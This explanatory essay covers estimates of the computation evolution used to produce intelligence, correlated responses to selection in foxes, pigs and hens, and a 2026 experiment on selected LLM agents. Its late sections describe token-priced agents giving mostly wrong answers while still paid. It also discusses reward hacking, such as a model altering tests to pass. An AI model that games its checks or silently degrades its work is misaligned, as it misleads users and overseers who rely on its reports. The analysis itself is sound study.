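Cotra (2020) estimated the total directly in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to try to predict how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. One of these, the Evolution Anchor, assumes that human methods would start from something like a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells and be about as efficient as natural selection.

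Cotra puts the first neurons about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She takes the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she credits with 10⁴ FLOP per second, and assumes that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so:

total = 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

In Shulman and Bostrom's calculation, 10²⁵ is a number of neurons, while in Cotra's it is a rate of computing. A computer would need to run at about 3 × 10³³ FLOP per second to complete Cotra's total in one year.

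Her total is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, even though she counts worms where they count insects. This is mildly reassuring about the number of animals, but it is little help in estimating how much computing each neuron requires, which accounts for the ten orders of magnitude between the ends of their range.

Cotra was sceptical of the Evolution Anchor and gave it a weight of 10%. She also calculated a Lifetime Anchor, based on the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, this is 10²⁴ FLOP. The Evolution Anchor is 17 orders of magnitude larger because it covers the evolution of a brain that can learn, whereas the Lifetime Anchor covers only the learning.

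Her forecast for transformative AI, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late to many people, but the Evolution Anchor is not the main reason. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the later estimate was 200%. It also finds that removing the more extreme anchors would barely have changed the forecast. (It gives the evolution figure as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹.)

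### The cost of a world

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra's total leaves out the computing needed to simulate an environment. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so evolving animals would need a simulated world to live in, just as a program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. Sempere could not say how much this would add, but thought it might be many orders of magnitude.

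His least computationally demanding example is the video game Minecraft, which he estimates needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running one game for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹. However, a single game could not hold 10²¹ worms. If every worm needed an environment that took as much computing as a game of Minecraft, the total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

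Animals could share a world, which would take much less computing. If the simulation used another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second for the environment, that would add 40% to Cotra's total. Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each 10-metre square would get 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, more than it takes to run a game of Minecraft. That seems generous for an animal the size of a dog. But the environment's total comes to only 4,000 FLOP per second for each worm, and nobody knows how detailed a worm's world must be for better nervous systems to give an advantage.

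Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would copy nature closely, since an artificial one could reward abstract reasoning more directly. They also consider using robots in the real world, which would avoid the need to simulate an environment. But the robots would have to be tested in real time, so important evolutionary steps might take millions of years.

Another critic, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose, estimated the computing needed to simulate every atom. The estimate assumes 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, a factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment, and one FLOP per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP per atom per second is almost certainly too little, but also that most of those atoms had no bearing on intelligence.

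Ege Erdil based his estimate on Earth's energy budget, which is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, would allow 10⁴⁷ erasures a year on this budget. Erdil then lowered this figure because Earth is about 100 times warmer, a FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real systems use far more energy than the limit, and most of the energy does not contribute to evolution. His final estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

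Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rate at which the human brain or body turns energy into computing. They obtained 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the body, and adopted the lower figure as their upper bound. That figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends heavily on how much of Earth's energy one assumes went into computing. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on about 20 watts would need about 10²⁷ joules for 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which is less than a millionth of Earth's energy budget over a billion years.

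| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, with the low end corrected | Neurons, mostly in insects, over a billion years | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Cotra | Nervous systems, with a worm as the average ancestor | 10⁴¹ |
| Erdil | Earth's energy budget, with deductions | 10⁴⁵ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
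| Meandering Moose | Atoms | 10⁶⁰ |

Estimates vary partly because they mix two quantities that Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish: the computing that evolution did and the computing people would need to reproduce its result. A simulation might have to calculate how water flows or how light falls on a leaf, calculations that evolution did not need. An energy budget can limit the computing that animals did without limiting the computing needed to simulate their environment.

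### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Every estimate in the table covers one planet, on which evolution produced intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom consider two possibilities. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, through a smooth series of small improvements from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, or it might require such luck that it arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the available evidence comes only from places where the event happened.

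Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar that bats use. The existence of bats is good evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Our own intelligence does not provide the same evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it had not evolved.

If only one suitable planet in a million produced intelligence, engineers who reran evolution should expect to simulate about a million planets, which would raise Cotra's computing estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil thought the correction was probably no larger than this and might not be needed.

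Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people come into existence, ten for heads and a thousand for tails, each in a numbered room. You know this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin fell heads and had a 1% chance if it fell tails, so finding yourself there makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is itself evidence for possibilities with more people. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so it is 100 times as likely before you learn your room number. Learning the number cancels this advantage and leaves even odds.

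The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. It does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, which is why many people distrust it. Anyone who accepts it and gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. Under the self-sampling assumption, if we compare ourselves with other evolved intelligent beings, our existence does not show whether intelligence evolves easily, so we need evidence that we could have failed to observe.

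### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Other clever animals provide some evidence that intelligence can evolve more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to do so.

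*Convergent evolution* is the evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Humans could have evolved on a planet where octopuses and crows stayed stupid, so the selection effect does not explain these animals' abilities. Those abilities are good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to crow-level intelligence without extraordinary luck.

The evidence has two gaps. First, all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so a lucky feature of that ancestor could have helped them all. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but always with light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, all of which the common ancestor already had. Second, no species other than humans has reached human-level intelligence. This might mean that the last step is very hard, or only that the first species to take it fills the niche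 a second would need. A crow's brain might also work in a way that cannot be extended to human abilities, just as a chess program cannot be extended to conversation.

The timing of human evolution suggests that intelligence probably required no more than a handful of "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. If *n* such steps must happen one after another, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Among the rare planets that succeed, the share that finish within the first 80% of the habitable period is therefore 0.8ⁿ. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, which should last about another 1.1 billion years. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would be at least this early, compared with 21% with seven steps and about 1% with 20.

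This reasoning limits the number of lucky steps but not how unlikely each one was. Robin Hanson explains why with an example of five locks that take between 36 seconds and 100 hours to pick on average. Among people who open all five within an hour, the three hardest locks take about equally long on average, and a lock that normally takes a million years would too. For the same reason, lucky steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the history of a planet where intelligence evolves, so at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

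Timing is also evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. If intelligence arose quickly wherever there was life, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Overall, the biological evidence moderately supports the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. It does not show how hard nervous systems were to evolve, but that matters less to engineers if they already have a good enough substitute for neurons.

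### Three meanings of "side effect"

If intelligence was a side effect of evolution, some other selection process might produce it by accident. People use "side effect" in three ways, and whether this conclusion follows depends on which one they mean.

Calling intelligence an unintended product of evolution may mean only that nobody aimed at it. That is also true of other evolved traits, such as teeth, so it does not help predict where intelligence will arise.

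Intelligence may be a by-product of selection on some other trait, just as selecting hens for bigger eggs also produces bigger hens. This explanation fits particular human abilities better than human intelligence as a whole. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy, and selection tends to shrink an organ that uses so much energy unless it helps the animal survive or reproduce. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, so selection cannot have built the brain for reading, and the same is true of calculus and chess. These skills probably depend on abilities that spread for other reasons.

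Finally, it may mean that selection rewarded only reproduction, and intelligence spread because it helped animals reproduce. This is the most plausible reading for general intelligence. Tool use in crows and octopuses supports it, since using tools helps an animal find food.

On this reading, selection for some other result can accidentally produce intelligence if each successive small increase in intelligence improves that result by more than its drawbacks worsen it. A program selected to run a business might gain a great deal from understanding the world, while one selected only to sort lists quickly would gain nothing.

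### Evolving complex behaviour in a computer

An experiment that Richard Lenski and three colleagues published in 2003 as *The evolutionary origin of complex features* shows that intermediate steps are important. They used populations of 3,600 digital organisms, the self-copying programs described in the previous section. An organism that performed a logical operation on numbers received extra processing time, which let it copy itself faster. The most complex operation, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and reports where they match. It requires at least 19 instructions.

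EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when eight simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded. Rewarding the simpler operations allowed selection to favour intermediate steps, and organisms could reuse parts of those operations to perform EQU. The series of graded tests that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for engineers would serve the same purpose.

The researchers had chosen to reward EQU and the steps leading up to it, so its appearance was not an accident. Nobody arranges such steps in nature, and Shulman and Bostrom's two possibilities differ mainly in whether they exist anyway on the way to human intelligence.

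More recent simulations leave out rewards for particular tasks. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes one by Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Their agents live on a grid, and a small neural network controls each one. The agents must find food and water to survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherit the network with random mutations. The agents do not learn during their lives, and nothing scores their behaviour.

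Where food lay far from water, agents with better sensors, such as a kind of compass, reliably evolved to make long journeys between the two. Better sensors also affected whether agents evolved to attack one another, since an attacker could win all the resources on a contested square. World size mattered as much, because useful behaviour in small worlds might appear and then vanish through bad luck or the spread of a harmful mutation, while larger populations could recover from such setbacks.

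The researchers wrote rules for the world that made fighting and foraging possible and useful, though no score rewarded either. Walsman hopes that larger worlds will produce something like a virtual octopus but does not know how large they would need to be. Each simulation so far has run on a single high-end chip. A month of continuous work on such a chip is about 10²¹ FLOP, 20 orders of magnitude below Cotra's total. The lack of an octopus so far is therefore little evidence that this method cannot produce one.

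### What predicting text changes

Gradient training produced broad abilities in a different way. Language models trained mainly to predict text can translate, write programs and answer questions on most subjects. These abilities developed because they reduce the loss. For example, a model predicting what follows "347 + 588 =" will do better if it can add. So the abilities are more like intelligence that spread because it helped animals reproduce than like a by-product such as larger hens.

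By September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 14 orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure for evolution. Later runs may well have been larger, but even a run a thousand times larger would fall 11 orders of magnitude short. However today's models compare with people, engineers built them without repeating evolution. That supports the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty, that engineers would find some way to produce intelligence. It does not support the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because these models did not come from a genetic algorithm.

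Language models learn from text, nearly all of which people wrote. Evolution produced those people's brains, and this is the same process whose computation Cotra was estimating. The models therefore start with a record of what evolved minds have noticed, worked out and argued about. Evolution had no such record, so the gap doesn't measure how much better gradient descent is than selection. Similarly, a student who learns calculus in a year isn't a better mathematician than Newton, even though mathematicians needed centuries to develop it.

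About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If each brain used 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in Cotra's Lifetime Anchor, all human thought to date comes to roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation in the training run, but only a millionth of Cotra's total for evolution. Most of evolution's computation therefore went into producing brains capable of writing the training text, and a training run does not have to repeat it.

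The models do not learn especially quickly either. Cotra calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. A comment on Cotra's later *two year update on my personal ai timelines* suggests that brains and machines face different limits on how much they can learn from. An animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in twice as much at a time, whereas engineers can add data much more easily. The amount of computing a brain does may therefore be a poor guide to how much a machine needs, even for similar abilities.

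Systems that learn without human examples would be a fairer comparison with evolution. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. But people had given it the rules, and it could only play Go. The Kempner agents start with even less and have so far learned to forage and fight. Only training on human writing has produced broad ability at an affordable cost, so no one yet knows how much computing a process that started without human knowledge would need to reach it.

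## How selecting for one trait changes others

Selecting hens for bigger eggs also makes the hens bigger, and a breeder who has measured how strongly the two traits are correlated can estimate by how much. Some of these correlated responses are harmful. For example, breeding pigs for lean meat makes them more fearful. In 2026, researchers produced a correlated response in language models. Agents that had to pay for the text they wrote became much worse at arithmetic over 25 rounds of selection, although they were not penalised for wrong answers.

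### Why traits change together

One gene can affect several traits, which geneticists call *pleiotropy*. Fox farmers in eastern Canada noticed that when they crossed two foxes with white markings, some of the offspring had tilted heads. Lord, Larson and colleagues take this as a sign that the two traits share a genetic cause (*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, 2019). If so, breeding foxes for white markings will also produce some with tilted heads.

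Separate genes can also be inherited together because they lie close to each other on a chromosome. This is called *linkage*, and its effects fade over generations because recombination sometimes separates the genes. If recombination separates them 1% of the time in each generation, half of the association remains after 69 generations. For genes on different chromosomes, half of the association disappears in one generation.

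Selecting for one trait can change another that shares no genes with it if both draw on the same limited resource. Suppose hens put 60 of every 100 units of energy into eggs, and selection raises this to 70. Unless they eat more, they have 30 units left for everything else instead of 40, so their resistance to disease may fall.

Finally, breeders may select at a lower level than they intended. A farmer wants a productive flock but chooses individual hens by how many eggs each one lays. If some hens lay well because they bully their neighbours, the farmer will breed more aggressive hens, and the flock may lay fewer eggs.

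### The breeder's equation

For a single trait, the response to selection is:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. *h*², the heritability, is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the added-up effects of genes. Suppose the heritability of egg weight is one half. If the chosen hens and cocks both come from eggs 4 grams heavier than average, the next generation's eggs will be 2 grams heavier on average.

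With several traits, the equation becomes:

change in the trait averages = *G*β

β lists how strongly selection favours each trait when the others are held constant. *G* is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. This is the force-and-metric form of Price's selection term described earlier, restricted to the variation that offspring inherit.

Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.6. Selection favours only the first, with a strength of 0.5, so β is (0.5, 0). Then:

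change in trait 1 = 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

change in trait 2 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3

The second trait changes by 60% as much as the first, although it makes no difference to which animals breed.

A breeder can prevent this by also selecting against the second trait, but doing so slows progress on the first. In the example, the breeder needs a β of −0.3 on the second trait to keep it from changing, and the first trait then changes by only 0.32 (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3). In general, if *r* is the genetic correlation between the traits, a fraction 1 − *r*² of the original gain remains. That is 64% here, 19% with a correlation of 0.9, and nothing if the traits are perfectly correlated.

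Gradient training can also produce correlated responses when two behaviours depend on the same parameters. Suppose training raises one behaviour of a network by following its gradient. A small step changes that behaviour by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. It changes a second behaviour by the learning rate times the dot product of the two behaviours' gradients, which is the sum, over all parameters, of the two slopes multiplied together. If both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, the second behaviour changes by 60% as much as the first. Selection among tiny random mutations gives the same ratio on average, because such mutations produce a covariance between the behaviours that is proportional to the dot product.

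### Belyaev's foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. Many domesticated species have floppy ears, curly tails or white patches that their wild relatives lack. Biologists now call these traits the *domestication syndrome*. Belyaev thought that people had always needed animals that tolerated them, and that selection for tameness had produced the other traits as side effects.

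Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes the first 40 years of Belyaev's fox-breeding experiment, which she continued after he died in 1985. It started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team scored the foxes for tameness at seven or eight months and bred only the tamest, in later years no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. Nobody trained the foxes, so that any tameness would come from their genes.

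By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked people, as dogs do. These "elite" foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. After 30 to 35 generations, they made up 70 to 80% of the population.

This speed is unsurprising given the breeder's equation. If the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females breed, the parents average about 1.7 standard deviations above the population mean for tameness. Trut estimates that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to people. Multiplying the two gives an average rise of about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, which would add up to six standard deviations in ten generations if that share stayed the same.

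Other traits changed too. White patches appeared between the eighth and tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, a few foxes had short legs or misaligned jaws. After 12 generations, the foxes' resting levels of stress hormones were slightly more than half those of a control group. The foxes also reached sexual maturity about a month earlier than other farm foxes and had one more pup per litter on average.

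Belyaev's explanation was pleiotropy. The hormones and brain chemicals that control fear also help control how an embryo develops, so selection on behaviour could alter the body. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) describes a more specific hypothesis. Cells from the embryo's neural crest migrate to many places, where they help form glands, cartilage, bone and pigment. If selection for tameness reduced the number of migrating cells, it could weaken the stress response, soften the ears and leave patches of fur without colour. Trut and a colleague found that a gene for white patches, called Star, delays the migration of future pigment cells by about two days. The delay explains how the patches form but does not connect them to tameness.

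### The challenge to the fox story

Dugatkin writes that the experiment started with what amounted to wild foxes. Lord and colleagues traced the animals to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start Russia's fox farms, and the mitochondrial DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment all matched Canadian foxes. (Trut had also written that the founders were farm foxes, already tamer than wild ones.)

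A photograph from 1922 shows a Canadian farmer holding a calm fox. Some of the Canadian foxes also had white patches, which the farmers had bred for, and a few had floppy ears. So selection for tameness in Siberia did not create these traits.

It could still have made them more common. Lord and colleagues compared the selected foxes with unselected ones from the Russian experiment:

| Trait | Selected for tameness | Unselected |
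|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

A correlated response can be an increase in a rare trait as well as the appearance of a new one, and the first two differences are large. But both populations descend from a small number of foxes and have passed through several bottlenecks, so chance could have made white patches common in one population and not in the other. The foxes selected for tameness are a single line. If several independent lines had all developed more white patches than their controls, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

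Lord and colleagues describe another test. If tameness and white patches share a genetic basis, the tamer foxes within the selected population should be more likely to have patches. The team found no published data on this for foxes. In rats selected for tameness, the genes for white spots were not inherited together with those for lower fear.

Some of the other changes may follow more directly from tameness. Fear and chronic stress suppress breeding in captive animals, so calmer foxes might breed for longer each year without any separate change to their reproductive system. In an early report from the experiment, foxes that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early, which fits this explanation.

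The evidence on skulls is mixed. Trut reported that the tame foxes had shorter, wider snouts than other farm foxes. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* measured skulls from wild foxes, unselected farm foxes and tame foxes, and found that all three groups differed in shape. The two farm groups differed less from each other than from the wild foxes. Much of the change therefore probably happened before selection for tameness began in 1959, though the samples were small.

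In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) accept some of the points about the foxes' origins, but they think Lord and colleagues' criteria are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domesticated animals share, such as smaller brains. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply that many of the brain-size comparisons used the wrong animals. One study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from domesticated horses.

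The experiment therefore remains good evidence that selection can quickly change behaviour and related stress hormones, but it is much weaker evidence that selection for tameness alone produces floppy ears and white fur.

### Breeding for yield

Modern farm animals provide evidence from much larger populations. In 1998, Wendy Rauw and colleagues reviewed the side effects of breeding broiler chickens, pigs and dairy cattle for high production, including problems with metabolism, reproduction and health. They attributed many of these problems to the animals' limited resources.

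In pigs, selection for rapid lean growth has favoured fearful, excitable animals and increased porcine stress syndrome, a condition in which stress can kill. It has also lowered the quality of the meat, making some pork pale, soft and wet, and some dark, firm and dry. According to *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, this happens because the changes in muscle that make these pigs grow faster also affect what happens to the muscle after slaughter.

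Breeding for production can make animals more nervous or aggressive, but the effect depends on which kind of production the breeder selects for and how the animals achieve it. The same review cites work in which selecting poultry for body weight at a young age reduced aggression. Hens bred to convert feed efficiently also interacted less with one another, perhaps saving energy for eggs. However, hens selected to lay more eggs and start laying earlier were more dominant and aggressive than unselected hens. A breeder therefore can't predict the side effect just from knowing that the animals were selected for production.

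### Hens that share a cage

*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop also tend to peck and cannibalise the others, so breeding from the best layers can reduce the total number of eggs. A table of each bird's own traits would not show why productive hens can be aggressive.

In an invented example, nine hens share each cage, and a hen in a peaceful cage lays 250 eggs a year. A hen that pecks lays 20 more, but causes each of her eight cage mates to lay 5 fewer. Within any mixed cage, a pecking hen lays 25 more eggs than a peaceful one, so a farmer who breeds from the best layers will spread pecking. Once every hen pecks, each gains 20 eggs and loses 40, so breeding from the best layers has reduced the flock's output from 250 eggs per hen to 230.

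Geneticists call the 20 eggs a direct effect and the loss of 5 an associative, or social, effect. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes how older breeding theory left out social effects by assuming that each animal's performance was independent of the others'. In this example, individual selection reduces output because a pecking hen makes the others lose 40 eggs in total, more than she gains.

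The farmer can avoid this by selecting whole cages instead of individual hens. The hens in a peaceful cage lay 2,250 eggs in total, compared with 2,230 in a cage with one pecking hen and 2,070 in a cage where all of them peck. Selecting the cages with the most eggs therefore favours peaceful hens, even if the farmer doesn't know about the pecking.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, applied group selection to White Leghorn hens in an experiment that began in 1982. Each shared cage held the daughters of one father, and Muir selected or rejected the family as a group. Annual mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that by then the hens were dying about as often as unselected hens that lived alone. Hens living alone had no neighbours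 to peck them, so the result suggests that group selection had removed most of the extra deaths caused by living together.

Muir's experiment shows that group selection can work quickly, but its control hens lived in single cages and it did not include a line bred from the best individual layers. It therefore doesn't measure how much more aggressive individual selection would have made the same hens. Experiments on other species compared the two methods directly. The biologist Charles Goodnight selected for leaf area in *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard, and found that leaf area responded to selection among groups but not among individuals. Michael Wade found the same for population size in flour beetles.

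Group selection works better when relatives are housed together, because a gene for peaceful behaviour then mostly benefits other carriers of the gene. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* lists this among several conditions that make group selection effective, along with small groups, little movement between them, and no breeding by survivors of failed groups. These conditions rarely occur together in the wild, but a poultry breeder can arrange all of them.

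### Selection in a market of language models

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, looked for a correlated response among AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round, all 20 answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

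Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, they instead paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write.

An agent with a negative balance went bankrupt, and the researchers removed it. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt. A third, neutral condition had no payments. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times, using the same ten sets of problems.

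The payment rules put the first agents under heavy pressure. In the accuracy market, an agent broke even if 80% of its answers were right, but the average agent started at 37%. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent wrote 309, so it lost 209 units per round and would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
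|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The token market roughly halved the amount of text, as one would expect. It also reduced accuracy to 10%, even though accuracy did not affect anyone's profits.

Accuracy and token use were linked because language models do better at long calculations when they write out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so selection had not created it. Prompts that evolved late in the accuracy market included the instruction "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "Silence is mandatory".

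These changes required very few new agents. In an average run, the token market added about 49 agents to the original 20, enough to replace the population about two and a half times. The accuracy market added only about 19, fewer than it started with. Selection could work this quickly because the first prompts already varied and because a rewrite, unlike the small mutations of living organisms, could change a prompt completely.

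In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The prompts never recombined, so the instructions that saved tokens spread together with everything else in the same prompt. As with perfectly linked genes, an irrelevant or harmful instruction could have spread to every agent this way.

### Separating selection from biased rewriting

Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition, where nothing favoured accurate agents. The rise was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. But there were only ten runs, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the rewriting itself favoured longer, more careful prompts. Such a bias would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term.

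The neutral condition is therefore a better comparison than the starting values. Its final accuracy was 67%, compared with 10% in the token market and 94% in the accuracy market. The token market thus lowered accuracy by 57 percentage points, while the accuracy market raised it by 27, less than half of the apparent rise from its starting value of 37%. Token use was also higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition (443 against 383), but the difference was not significant. So the experiment shows convincingly that charging for tokens reduced accuracy, but not that rewarding accuracy increased token use.

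Pilgrim and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept the experiment simple on purpose. They used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The agents never traded or communicated with one another. The researchers chose the task because they already knew that written reasoning improves accuracy.

The biggest difference from a real market is that the token market paid for every answer without checking it. Customers who noticed that nine out of ten answers were wrong would presumably stop paying. The result is more relevant to work that customers cannot easily check, such as a summary of a long document that nobody else has read. Real users of AI systems do pay for tokens, so the pressure to write less is realistic.

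### Why this differs from ordinary reward hacking

The result resembles reward hacking, since agents that gave useless answers collected payments meant for an arithmetic service. Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish the two because no agent exploited anything. The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. Each agent followed its prompt, and selection changed which prompts were common. Reading the agents' reasoning would not have revealed a plan to save money, because no agent had one.

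They also say that they never specified a reward function. This argument is weaker because the payment rule, whether called a reward or a price, had the same role as a fitness score in determining which agents survived. They themselves compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.

Unlike ordinary reward hacking, a correlated response can happen even when the score measures exactly what it should. The token charge was meant to reduce the amount of text, and the surviving agents did write less, but they also became less accurate, which the charge did not measure. Similarly, a breeder who selects for heavier eggs gets bigger hens even if she weighs the eggs correctly. In ordinary reward hacking, the high score is misleading, as when a programming model passes its tests by altering them. Measuring the rewarded trait better can prevent that, but it would not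 have helped here because the researchers already counted tokens accurately. To protect accuracy, they would have had to measure and reward it too.

### When a side effect can be predicted

Someone who had tested a few hundred varied prompts before the token market opened would have seen that the shorter answers were usually wrong, and could have predicted that charging for tokens would lower accuracy. They could also have estimated how much of the token saving would remain if accuracy were kept constant. If the correlation of 0.82 behaved like a genetic one, about a third would remain, since 1 − 0.82² is 0.33.

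The size of a response is harder to predict than its direction. With a correlation of 0.82, the breeder's equation implies that accuracy should change about 1.5 times as much per token when selection favours accuracy as when it favours fewer tokens. In the experiment, accuracy rose by 0.44 percentage points for each extra token in the accuracy market and fell by 0.18 points for each token saved in the token market, a ratio of 2.4. Biased rewriting explains some of the mismatch. The equation also assumes a straight-line relationship, but accuracy can't fall below zero, so it had much less room to fall than to rise.

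Selection itself can also change the correlation between traits. Suppose ten genes increase both growth and fertility, while ten others increase growth and reduce fertility by equal amounts. The effects cancel out, so the breeder measures a correlation of zero. If the breeder then selects for both traits, the first ten genes soon spread to every animal and stop contributing variation. Only the other ten still vary, so the correlation is now −1, and any further gain in growth will reduce fertility.

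A change of surroundings can also create or remove a connection between traits. In single cages, a hen's aggression cannot harm other hens, so a breeder who tests hens there will find no connection between a hen's egg production and her neighbours' deaths. The connection appears when the hens move into shared cages. In the token market, the connection between brevity and wrong answers would probably have disappeared if the agents had had a calculator, because they could then have been both brief and right.

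The equation is no use for a trait that nobody has thought to measure. ES training on the Countdown puzzle, described earlier, reduced some models' general knowledge, and the puzzle scores did not show this. Breeders partly protect themselves by keeping an unselected line and comparing it with the selected one on as many traits as they can, including ones they have no reason to worry about. AI developers can do the same with an earlier version of a model, but only for behaviour they test. Pilgrim and colleagues measured accuracy and token use, so the results from neither market would have shown whether an agent whose prompt demands silence also fails to warn a customer that a question contains a mistake.

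## How systems exploit the score and what else they learn from it

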